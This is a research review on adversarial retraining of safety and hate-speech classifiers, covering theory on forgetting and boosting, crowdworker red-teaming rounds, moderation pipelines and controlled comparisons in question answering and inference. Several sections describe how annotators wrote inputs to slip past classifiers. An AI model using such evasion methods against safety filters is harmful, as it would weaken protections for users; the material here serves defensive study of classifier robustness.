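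The networks were very small, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and the original ones got only 73% and 68% of their training items right. The simulation also tested each version on its own training items, so it measured how well the networks fitted known errors, not how well they handled new ones.

Another experiment with image models found little benefit from repetition. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) compared eight rounds of generating difficult images and retraining on them to a single round that used the same total amount of data. The first of the eight rounds improved the model the most, and after all eight it performed about as well as after the single round.

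### The link to boosting

The floor seems to conflict with boosting, which also trains new classifiers on the errors of old ones but can bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero. *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) introduced boosting with a majority vote of three classifiers. The first trains on ordinary data, the second on data that the first gets half right and half wrong, and the third only on items about which the first two disagree. If each has an error rate of at most α on its own training distribution, the vote's error rate is at most 3α² − 2α³. When α is 5%, this bound is 0.73%. Replacing each of the three classifiers with a three-classifier vote of its own lowers the bound to 0.016%, which is already below the 0.03% floor, and further repetition brings it closer to zero.

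The two methods weight the training data differently. Shirali and colleagues' simple loop mixes whole error sets, so an input that makes up one fortieth of every set never makes up more than one fortieth of the mix. Later boosting methods such as AdaBoost weight each item separately and increase its weight whenever a version gets it wrong. An input that every version gets wrong soon makes up more than ε of the training data, and the next version has to get it right.

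Shirali and colleagues analyse a version of their loop that works like AdaBoost. With ε at 5%, its guaranteed error rate falls below the floor after 20 rounds and continues towards zero. They consider it impractical because it requires calculating weights over all possible inputs and sampling from all traffic. Developers can apply boosting to a fixed set of labelled examples, but this gives no guarantee for attack families missing from that set, and it would keep increasing the weight of mislabelled items.

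### How far the result applies to safety classifiers

The proof shows that a training method allowed an error of ε could produce the bad sequence of versions, but it doesn't show that any real method would. Old mistakes also take 2/ε rounds to return, which is 40 rounds in the example above. The longest experiment Shirali and colleagues knew of, in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), ran for 20 rounds.

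The assumption about finders makes the loop look better than it is. Real finders may miss whole groups of errors, like the clusters that uncertainty sampling never selects. Suppose version 1 gets 5% of the traffic wrong and the finders report only half the kinds of error it makes. Versions 2 and 3 could then repeat the other half, and the vote would still get 2.5% of the traffic wrong, 80 times the floor. The proof also assumes that the traffic stays fixed, but attackers change their methods once a filter blocks them.

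The guarantees also apply to a vote of all versions, but developers usually deploy only the latest one. In the example with 3,200 inputs, each version alone gets 40 wrong, or 1.25%, compared with 0.03% for the vote. A developer who deployed only the latest version would see the same error rate every round, even though 39 of the 40 errors moved to different inputs.

The guarantee for the latest version generally weakens with each retraining, because the original data make up a shrinking share of the training set. If all parts of the training set are the same size and ε is 5%, the limit on the latest version's error rate on the original data rises from 5% for version 1 to 10% for version 2 and 15% for version 3. Keeping the original data at half of every training set would hold this limit at 10%. Another option would be to run three versions and take a vote, which would require roughly three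 times as much computation.

Much depends on how small ε is. Large language models can fit their training data far more closely than the small networks in the simulations. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that a model with enough capacity can learn new data without forgetting, as long as training also includes past data. In one small experiment, this eliminated forgetting, which is close to the case of perfect training. But the paper also finds that forgetting depends on the size of the dataset and on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026), a theoretical study of training that retains all past data, finds that training first on tasks with a stronger signal can also help prevent forgetting.

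### Guarantees under other assumptions

Other theoretical work reaches more favourable conclusions by changing how the classifier learns from each error. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study an attacker who can see the current classifier and choose inputs to fool it. After each successful attack, the learner receives the input and its correct label, and updates the classifier. They proved that the number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes an attacker can force on the best possible learner.

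For a single cut-off with a million possible positions, the limit is 19 mistakes, because the learner can choose its guesses so that each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining positions. If the cut-off can lie anywhere on a continuous line, there is no limit. The result also requires that some classifier in the family classifies every attack correctly. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may be hard to implement and note that ordinary adversarial training has no comparable guarantee.

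*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a way to correct a classifier's errors without retraining it. Outsiders submit a group of inputs on which the classifier does badly, together with a replacement model for that group. If the replacement passes a test on separate data, the system uses it for that group and keeps the old classifier for all other inputs. A further check prevents later replacements from noticeably worsening performance on groups that earlier ones improved.

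Each accepted patch must reduce the overall error rate by some minimum amount, so the process has to end. If the classifier starts with an error rate of 5% and the minimum is 0.1 percentage points, it can accept at most 50 patches. The method is designed for local repair, and it guarantees against forgetting. However, a patch that fixed only an attack family making up one input in 10,000 could never meet that minimum, even if the classifier had missed the whole family. The proof also calls for hundreds of millions of labelled test items, even for a minimum of one percentage point. And the test can use only the kinds of data that the developers already have, so it can't confirm a repair for an attack family missing from that data.

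*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) drops the assumption that finders discover everything. It gives each group of attacks some chance of discovery and repair in each round, and this chance may shrink over time. The defender is certain to repair the group eventually if the chances add up to infinity, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. If they shrink faster, to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the group has a 50% chance of never being repaired. The proof assumes that repairs last, which is not true when version 41 brings back the errors of version 1.

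## Hate speech and offensive language: several rounds of human attack and retraining

Between 2019 and 2024, three research groups ran the retraining loop with annotators as the attackers. The classifiers were small language models by current standards. Retraining helped the classifiers catch many of the attacks in all three studies, but its effect on other content was less consistent.

### Three rounds against an offensive-language classifier

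In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) first trained a classifier, A0, on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that were too offensive to send to a new acquaintance online but that A0 would classify as safe. The researchers collected 1,000 messages that met both conditions, added them to the training data to produce A1, and repeated the process to produce A2 and A3. From the second round on, a message had to be classified as safe by both A0 and the latest version.

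They also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. They trained S1, S2 and S3 on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 of these messages, respectively. The table gives F1 scores for the offensive class. Each attack test set has 100 offensive messages and 900 safe ones.

| Test set | A0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
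| Messages written with no classifier to beat | 68.1 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Attacks, round 1 | 0 | 51.7 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Attacks, round 2 | 0 | 10.8 | 26.4 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Attacks, round 3 | 0 | 12.3 | 17.1 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |

The zeros are there by design, because each round contains only messages that fooled A0 and the version under attack.

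A3 caught 86 of the 100 offensive messages in round 1, 59 in round 2 and 50 in round 3. It did slightly better than A2 on the first two rounds, so the third retraining did not undo the earlier repairs. S3, trained on the same number of new offensive examples, caught 58, 20 and 8. Ordinary offensive messages therefore partly fixed A0's weaknesses but did little against the later attacks. Researchers in question answering later ran randomised comparisons of the two ways of collecting data.

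On the Wikipedia comments, A3's miss rate was 13.9%, down from 18.5% for A0, but its F1 score was about five points lower because the number of false alarms rose about two and a half times. On the messages written with no classifier to beat, A3 also missed fewer than S3 (8% compared with 15%) but raised more false alarms. After training each A classifier, the researchers adjusted its threshold to get the best F1 score on attack messages, so some of the reduction in misses on ordinary content may come from a lower threshold.

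All 100 offensive round 3 messages in the test set fooled A2, yet A1 caught 22 of them. This suggests that retraining moved part of the blind spot, although using only messages that fooled A2 exaggerates the effect. A fairer check uses every message that workers submitted in round 3, successful or not. Of these, 64.9% fooled A0 but not A2, and only 0.8% fooled A2 but not A0. A2 missed about one in 20 of the messages that A0 caught.

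The attacks also became harder to write. Workers had two attempts at each of five points, and their average score fell from 4.56 in round 1 to 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. It rose to 2.89 in a fourth round, when the researchers let workers attack A3 with replies in a conversation, where a harmless-looking sentence can be offensive because of what came before it. Training on single messages had not prepared A3 for these attacks, which required a classifier that could also read the earlier conversation.

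### Four rounds of hate speech

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger version of the experiment. Twenty trained annotators produced 41,255 entries over four rounds, 54% of them hateful. The first classifier, M1, had been trained on 11 public datasets with 468,928 entries. Annotators attacked M1 in round 1, M2 in round 2 and so on. After each round, the researchers added its entries to the training data for the next classifier.

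Annotators tried to trigger false alarms as well as misses. From round 2, half of the entries were made by slightly editing another entry so that its correct label reversed, for instance by changing the target from a minority group to the local council. In rounds 3 and 4, annotators also took ideas from real hateful content online.

The first three rows below show how each classifier did on the entries written during its own round. The other rows give macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and acceptable entries, on separate test data from each round.

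| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New entries that fooled the classifier | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Hateful entries missed | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |
| Acceptable entries flagged | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| Macro F1, round 1 test | 44.8 | 90.2 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| Macro F1, round 2 test | 54.4 | 66.1 | 77.1 | 78.0 |
| Macro F1, round 3 test | 66.1 | 62.9 | 77.0 | 75.9 |
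| Macro F1, round 4 test | 60.9 | 60.9 | 74.8 | 76.0 |

The rate at which annotators fooled the classifier halved, but the miss rate stopped falling after the first retraining. M4 missed 31.7% of new hateful entries, slightly more than M2. The later improvement in the overall rate came from fewer false alarms. (The paper's text swaps the figures for hateful and acceptable entries, but its breakdown by type of hate confirms the order shown here.)

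A steady miss rate could still reflect progress if the attacks were getting harder, and they probably were. Annotators gained experience, and for most of their original entries they could see in real time whether the classifier was fooled. They also wrote more entries with subtle hostility, which the researchers call animosity. These rose from 15% of hateful entries in round 2 to 29% in round 4, and were among the types that classifiers missed most often.

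### Harder tests and better models

M4's score falls from 92.0 on the round 1 test set to about 76 on the last two. Annotators wrote each test set to fool a stronger classifier than the last, so fewer easy cases remain. Later classifiers do better on most of the test sets because they have trained on more entries written to fool a classifier. Difficulty also depends on the classifier, since M1 scores 44.8 on round 1, which was written to fool it, and 66.1 on round 3.

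Scores on a single test set are easier to compare because the questions stay the same. M2, which had trained on round 1, gained 45 points on that round's test. It gained 12 on round 2 but lost three on round 3 and gained nothing on round 4, so the improvement was mostly limited to the round it had trained on. M3, which added round 2, gained about 14 points on each of rounds 3 and 4, so its improvement transferred to rounds outside its training data. Adding round 3 to produce M4 changed the scores on rounds 3 and 4 by only about one point each, roughly the variation between training runs.

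Most of the improvement seems to have come from round 2. A classifier trained on that round alone scored 77.4 on round 3 and 74.9 on round 4, close to M4's results, while one trained only on round 1 scored 47.7 and 52.4. Round 2 introduced the edited pairs and gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to try, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

These gains may not carry over fully to other people's writing. When Vidgen and colleagues first held some annotators' entries out of training, performance dropped substantially, so the classifier had partly learned individual annotators' habits. They then drew about half of each test set from annotators whose entries were not in the training data. The test sets also contain far more hate than normal traffic, and none covers the public data that M1 had trained on. The results therefore cannot show how many real posts M4 would miss,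 or whether it had become worse on ordinary ones.

HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short test cases, gives some outside evidence. It covers 18 ways of expressing hate and 11 kinds of acceptable content that resemble them. Accuracy rose from 60% for M1 to 95% for M4. M2 scored 91% on hateful cases but only 67% on acceptable ones, where it did worse than M1. As Vidgen and colleagues point out, a good HateCheck score shows only that a classifier lacks particular weaknesses. The weaknesses they suggested to annotators in round 2 were also similar to the ones HateCheck tests, so HateCheck was not a fully independent test.

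Later researchers tested LFTW, a classifier trained on this dataset, on AI-generated text. *HateBench* (2025) ranked it third among the detectors tested, with an F1 score of 82.5 against 86.4 for the best. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) again placed it near the top, but found that detectors did much worse on human-written samples. New topics remain a problem for moderation tools. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that several commercial services had low recall on hate about recent events, such as the war in Ukraine, and describes adapting LFTW and two other models to those topics with further training.

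### Which rounds helped in a German dataset

The third study, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, produced GAHD, a set of 10,996 German examples. They used a different collection method in each of four rounds:

1. Annotators attacked the classifier with their own ideas.
2. Annotators checked machine translations of Vidgen and colleagues' examples that the classifier had got wrong, and added some examples of their own.
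3. The classifier read a million newspaper sentences, and annotators checked some of those it had flagged. Nearly all were false alarms.
4. Annotators edited difficult examples to reverse their labels, and again added some of their own.

Training on all four rounds raised macro F1 on GAHD's own test set from 62.3 to 82.2. Performance on ordinary web data fell slightly once the training data included round 2.

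The rounds differed in size, so the researchers also added 800 examples from each round to the original training data, and then 800 drawn from all the rounds together. The table shows accuracy on the German version of HateCheck and on three of its categories.

| Examples added | Hateful share of source | All of HateCheck | Direct threats | Implicit insults | Neutral statements about protected groups |
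|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.8% | 93.6% | 74.5% | 35.7% |
| 800 from round 1 | 46% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 71.1% | 82.1% |
| 800 from round 2 | 74% | 78.0% | 99.3% | 97.9% | 4.3% |
| 800 from round 3 | 1.5% | 74.7% | 66.5% | 43.5% | 80.7% |
| 800 from round 4 | 39% | 78.1% | 55.7% | 44.2% | 93.6% |
| 800 from all rounds | 42% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| All 7,701 training examples | 42% | 89.0% | 93.6% | 90.4% | 94.3% |

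Across all the tests, rounds 1 and 4, which people wrote by hand, helped more than rounds 2 and 3. But no single round raised HateCheck accuracy by more than three points. The mixture of the same size raised it by almost ten, about 80% of the gain from the full training set.

The results for each category show why mixing the rounds worked better. Round 2 was mostly hateful and taught the classifier to flag more. After training on it, the classifier caught nearly every threat and implicit insult but also flagged almost every neutral statement about a protected group. The other rounds had the opposite effect. After training on round 4, the classifier missed 44% of direct threats, up from 6%, but its overall score still rose by 1.3 points because false alarms fell. A mixed sample of 800 would contain about 300 examples from round 2 and 235 from round 3, and their effects partly cancel out.

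Balancing the labels does not explain the whole benefit. Round 4 had almost the same share of hateful examples as the mixture, yet its overall score was 8.5 points lower, so variety in the examples probably mattered too. Even training on the full dataset moved the blind spot somewhat. The miss rate rose from 3.6% to 17.9% for hateful statements with one kind of misspelling, and from about 2% to 9% for hate phrased as a question.

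### Retraining in moderation systems

A company with a live service can also take training examples from its own traffic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its moderation classifier. The latest version scored a large random sample of traffic, and the developers sent reviewers some items chosen at random, some with high scores for a harmful category, and some picked by uncertainty sampling. They then retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

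Choosing items this way found 10 to 22 times as much harmful content as random selection, depending on the category. Hateful threats made up 0.03% of randomly chosen items and 0.67% of those the system chose, so a batch of 2,000 would contain about 13 threats instead of fewer than one. In an experiment with three rounds of about 2,000 new items each, the system's choices improved the classifier more than random ones did in every category. But if the classifier confidently passed a threat, reviewers could see it only if it was in the random part of the sample.

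OpenAI's staff also red-teamed each new version before release. The problems Markov and colleagues describe from this were false alarms. The classifier gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets, and it misclassified "I hate black cats" as racism. The developers wrote and generated new examples to correct such errors.

Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples improved detection of hateful content, which they targeted, but worsened detection of graphic violence. On a score from 0 to 1 that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551 and graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. Adding 60,000 labelled items from real traffic then raised the two scores to 0.843 and 0.443.

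More recent work suggests that active learning helps mainly by finding rare harmful content. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They used a language model to narrow 278,000 comments to about 26,000 that discussed immigration, of which roughly a fifth were hostile. They then ran ten rounds of selection and retraining, adding 50 labels each time. None of the four selection methods reliably beat random choice. The filter had already made hostile comments much easier to find, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold for unfiltered content.

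The video platform Kuaishou retrains its classifier every day on the classifier's apparent mistakes. According to *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the platform collects videos where the classifier's decision conflicts with users' reactions, such as reports and dislikes. Human reviewers decide whether the classifier or the users were right, and a few hundred cases go into each update. In a live test, the system reduced the rate of user reports by 24% on one of the company's services and 19% on another. The test did not compare updated and frozen versions, so how much the daily retraining contributed is unknown. User reports, which have known gaps, were also both the training signal and the measure of success.

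Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, give a clearer test of updates. They left the guard model Llama-Guard-3 unchanged and added a small layer that reads the model's internal state, estimates whether its answer is wrong, and reverses answers that are probably wrong. They then introduced a new category of harm into simulated traffic, repeating the test ten times for each of ten categories. When the estimated errors rose, the system collected labels and retrained only the added layer. It accepted an update only if the share of harmful items caught and the share of acceptable items blocked both stayed within a set tolerance of their earlier levels on held-out traffic.

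With a limited labelling budget, 79 of the 100 cases passed. The other 21 would have required retraining the guard model itself. An update that flags everything would fail this acceptance test, but a rare family could still get worse without changing the average much. The new categories also did not adapt to the repairs the way human attackers would.

### Disputed labels

As the obvious misses run out, people disagree about more of those that remain. Vidgen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It fell from 0.815 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. The rise in animosity probably explains part of the fall, since people disagree about it more often than about open abuse. The figures also include objections that an entry was unrealistic, so not all of the disagreement was about whether entries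 were hateful.

Goldzycher and colleagues avoided this decline. They told annotators to write examples that were clearly hateful or clearly acceptable, and they tightened the rules after round 1, for instance on which migrant groups count as protected. Agreement on a similar scale was 0.83 in round 1, 0.99 for new examples in round 2 and 0.89 in round 4. The labels are cleaner, but the dataset contains less of the borderline content that a moderation system has to judge.

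Even with careful instructions, annotators can disagree about ambiguous comments. Hakimi and colleagues asked annotators separately whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays those groups negatively. Agreement improved on an early trial with a single question, but alpha still reached only 0.43 to 0.49. Two annotators agreed on over 90% of comments about the clearest topics and on 56–69% about the most contested. Classifiers mislabelled a few comments in nine out of ten training runs, whether people or language models had supplied the labels. One of these comments contained a sarcastic remark that could be mocking either tolerance or the demand that immigrants assimilate. Adding such a comment to the training data as a miss would teach the classifier one reading of it, which other reviewers might reject.

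Retraining can make this worse by concentrating disputed items in the training data, as Shirali and colleagues' theorem on random labels predicts. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, report a case from Google's search advertising. Reviewers disagreed about which combinations of search and advertisement were offensive, which limited an early classifier's accuracy. Repeating the rare offensive examples in training helped little and often amplified the labelling errors. Larger classifiers often became more confident in their wrong answers.

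Google responded by combining several reviewers' votes, keeping labels only from reviewers who did well on unambiguous test items, and sending likely labelling mistakes to experts. These included items that reviewers had labelled offensive but an early classifier had confidently passed as safe. Without this check, a safe item mislabelled as offensive would enter the next round as an especially serious miss.

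OpenAI looked for labelling errors by splitting its training data in two, training a classifier on each half and testing it on the other. Staff then audited a sample of the items where the classifier's output differed from the label. If more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, reviewers relabelled all the disputed items. This method can find isolated mistakes, but not a harmful item that both the reviewer and the classifier marked as acceptable.

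## Adversarial against ordinary training data: controlled comparisons in question answering and inference

A classifier that improves after retraining on its misses may have benefited from those misses in particular or just from having more data. Telling these apart requires a second model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Dinan and colleagues made this comparison for offensive language, but with only 3,000 new examples. Larger comparisons exist in question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage, and in natural language inference, where it judges whether a statement follows from a passage. Both fields also have many test sets from unrelated sources, which makes it easier to see how well an improvement generalises.

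### A distracting sentence in a new position

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested 16 published question-answering models on Wikipedia paragraphs with a misleading sentence added at the end. To write the sentence, a program changed names, numbers or adjectives in the question, attached a made-up answer and turned the result into a statement. The question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Such sentences rarely confused people, but the models' average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. (In question answering, F1 measures how closely the words of the model's answer match the correct answer.)

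They then retrained one model, BiDAF, on its original training questions plus a copy of each question with a distracting sentence added to its paragraph. For a further test, they moved the sentence to the start of the paragraph and used a different set of made-up answers.

| Test questions | F1, original training data | F1, distractors added to training |
|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 75.8 | 75.1 |
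| Distractor at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distractor at the start, new made-up answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining recovered 87% of the loss from the original distractor but only 12% of the loss from the altered one. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had just learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual made-up answers. They changed the distractor's position and its made-up answers at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered more. The model had seen a distractor for every training question, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the result.

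### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model may fail on a new kind of input because its training data contained nothing similar, or because a model of that design has trouble learning to handle such input. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these cases apart. They fine-tuned a trained model on a small number of the difficult examples, then tested it on other difficult examples and on its original test set.

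| Score on difficult examples | Score on original test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to near the original score | Stays high | The training data had a gap |
| Stays low | Stays the same | The model has a weakness |
| Usually rises | Falls | The new examples conflict with the old data |

They applied this to several sets of difficult inference examples. One set added an irrelevant phrase containing a negation to each statement. An inference model called ESIM needed only 100 of these examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set, to close over 90% of the gap. Further training on misspelled examples closed little of the gap, even for a version of the model that also read words letter by letter.

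The third outcome occurred with arithmetic. After training on 100 examples, ESIM did as well on numerical problems as it had on its original test, but its original score fell substantially. It had probably not learned arithmetic. Three simple rules correctly label more than 80% of the numerical problems, partly because 35% of them contain "more than" or "less than" and nearly all of those have the same label.

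Jia and Liang's distractors also produced the third outcome. With 400 examples, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap but lost 7% on ordinary questions. In Jia and Liang's own experiment, which mixed the distractors with all the original data, the loss was under one point. This suggests that much of the larger loss came from continuing to train on the new examples alone. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) similarly reports that training RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples of questions about tables improved its score on altered examples but lowered it on the original tests.

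A safety team could use the same method before paying for a large collection of misses. If a hundred examples of an attack family close the gap, the training data probably lacked that family. If they make no difference, the team may need a different model or different inputs. But Liu and colleagues warn that the method is uninformative when nearly all the examples have the same label, because the model can learn to give that label every time. A batch of misses would therefore need acceptable items alongside the harmful ones. A closed gap also shows only that the model can now handle examples from the same source, as BiDAF could when the distractor came at the end.

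### A randomised trial

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran the most careful comparison of adversarial and ordinary data. The study involved 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned these writers to try to fool BERT, try to fool ELECTRA, or write questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions for each. Base pay was the same, but writers trying to fool a model earned a bonus for every question it got wrong. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

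The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. For each passage, the first set received whichever of the five questions had fooled BERT, the second received the same number chosen at random from all five, and the third received the same number of ordinary questions. The table shows results for RoBERTa, which the question writers had not been trying to fool. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one, averaged separately over three adversarial test sets from earlier research and over 12 other question-answering datasets.

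| Training data | Adversarial test sets | 12 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 11,300 questions that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| 11,300 random questions from adversarial writers | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| 11,300 ordinary questions | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Original 23,100 questions | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Original plus questions that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Original plus random questions from adversarial writers | 37.0 | 47.0 |
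| Original plus ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |

Training on adversarial questions clearly helped on the adversarial test sets, but ordinary questions usually did better on the 12 other datasets. RoBERTa did worse on 11 of the 12 when trained only on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary ones. When the researchers retrained BERT itself, ordinary data was significantly ahead on nine of the 12, by more than ten points on six of them. The main exception was DROP, whose questions often require arithmetic and were also collected adversarially. The adversarial advantage was less dependable for ELECTRA, and was no longer significant once the training data included the original questions.

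The rows that include the original data are the closest to what safety developers do, which is to add misses to an existing training set. Adding only the successful attacks lowered RoBERTa's average on the other datasets by more than four points. Adding a random selection of attacks, successful or not, gave the same gain on adversarial tests without that loss. Developers who keep only a red team's successes may therefore be discarding useful data.

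One reason may be that successful attacks leave out whatever the model already does well. BERT seems to have been good at dates, and writers who noticed this had an incentive to avoid them. In evaluation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of those that fooled BERT. A model trained on questions that fooled BERT therefore gets little practice with dates. Labelling errors may also have contributed, because a question with a wrong answer key looks like a successful attack. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, although the researchers discarded everything written by workers who made too many errors.

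### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected their data in a single round, with fixed models. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* reports an experiment that ran for 20 rounds. To make this affordable, the researchers used only ten passages, on subjects from sound to yellow fever. Crowdworkers wrote statements that either followed from a passage or did not. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that was retrained after every round on everything that group had written.

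Each group wrote 550 statements a round, or 11,000 in total. At least three other workers checked every label, and the researchers dropped statements if the checkers disagreed too much. For the final test, the researchers and other specialists wrote about 1,000 new statements on the same ten passages, without a model to fool.

Ordinary data produced the most accurate model for the first four rounds, but its gains soon levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on attacks against the updated model was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The model trained on attacks against the fixed model scored in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. People scored 93.2%, so a sizeable gap remained even with about 690 examples per passage. The 20-round gain is compatible with Shirali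 and colleagues' proof because the proof concerns the worst case rather than a typical run.

The researchers also trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the three datasets to check whether the adversarial examples were useful to a model other than the one they were written against. ALBERT was 69.1% accurate before this training.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements kept after checking | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
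| ALBERT's accuracy after training | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Labels a model can guess without the passage | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

The order is the same, but the advantage of the updated-model data over ordinary data shrinks to 2.7 points, or 16% fewer errors. This suggests that part of the original gain was probably specific to the model under attack. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but the researchers judged a small number of adversarial statements better value than many ordinary ones.

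None of the datasets helped outside the ten passages. On two established inference test sets, the three round-20 models scored about the same as one another and as the starting model, which had trained on none of the new data.

### Why the two studies differ

The choice of test set explains much of the apparent conflict. On material from other sources, adversarial data usually did worse than ordinary data in the randomised trial and no better in the 20-round study. Neither result supports the idea that training a model on its errors makes it better in general. The large gain after 20 rounds was on new statements about the ten passages used in training. The gain included statements that weren't written to fool a model, so the model had learned more than how to handle a few tricks, but it did not extend beyond those passages.

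For a safety classifier, the passages might correspond to a fixed list of harmful topics. Twenty rounds of attack on weapons and fraud could make a classifier much better at both, including on ordinary requests, without improving it on a topic no attacker had tried.

The number of rounds also matters. The trial had one, and ordinary data also led early in the longer study. But more rounds bring more examples as well as updated models, and the two studies spread their examples differently. The trial's BERT training set had about three questions for each of 3,412 passages. With so few, questions chosen because a model failed on them may leave out most of what a passage contains, whereas hundreds per passage can include enough unusual cases to cover it well. Updating the model added to the gain but wasn't essential, since data from attacks on the fixed model also overtook ordinary data by round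 20.

Diversity probably explains some of the benefit of updating the model. Once a trick stops working, writers have to find another, and the statements written against the updated model had the widest vocabulary and were the least alike. Vidgen and colleagues' hate speech classifier also resisted later attacks better after a second, more varied round. But diversity can't be the whole explanation. Statements written against the fixed model were slightly more alike than ordinary ones by the similarity measure, yet training on them still produced a better model. They were longer and harder to label without reading the passage, so a model had less opportunity to succeed through shortcuts.

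### Results with newer language models

The closest recent counterpart to these experiments gives little support to training on errors. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 10,000 inference examples. They then replaced up to 500 examples per label with ones the trained model had got wrong, and trained the original model again on the new set of 10,000. For comparison, they did the same with random examples and with examples the model was least certain about. The accuracy figures below are averages over test sets from other sources, which the researchers split by difficulty.

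| Examples swapped in | Harder outside sets | Easier outside sets | Wrong labels among examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 79.6% | 4% |
| Random | 59.5% | 79.2% | – |
| Misclassified | 59.4% | 78.6% | 54% |
| Uncertain | 61.1% | 80.3% | 24% |

Training on misclassified examples did no better than training on random ones. Average accuracy changed little, but accuracy rose by almost seven points on one of the harder sets and fell by more than four on another. Results on outside sets do vary a good deal between training runs, however. Uncertain examples helped on the harder sets, and the gain was statistically significant when the researchers used 20 training runs instead of five.

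Doubtful labels may explain this result, based on the last column. One of the researchers read 50 examples of each kind and disagreed with more than half the labels on the misclassified ones. Some of these disagreements are differences of opinion, since inference labels are often debatable, but a model trained on these examples would still receive many doubtful corrections. The examples came from an existing dataset whose labels nobody had rechecked, whereas several people had checked every statement in the 20-round study. The result is therefore mainly a warning about unverified misses. It is not a good reason for safety teams to train on uncertain items instead, because uncertainty sampling leaves out confident misses.

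In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a large model write problems resembling those a smaller model was unsure about, trained the smaller model on them, and repeated the cycle. On four mathematics and logic datasets, the smaller model performed better than when the same number of examples was generated all at once. Choosing problems by the smaller model's uncertainty also worked better than choosing them by how far its answers were from the correct ones.

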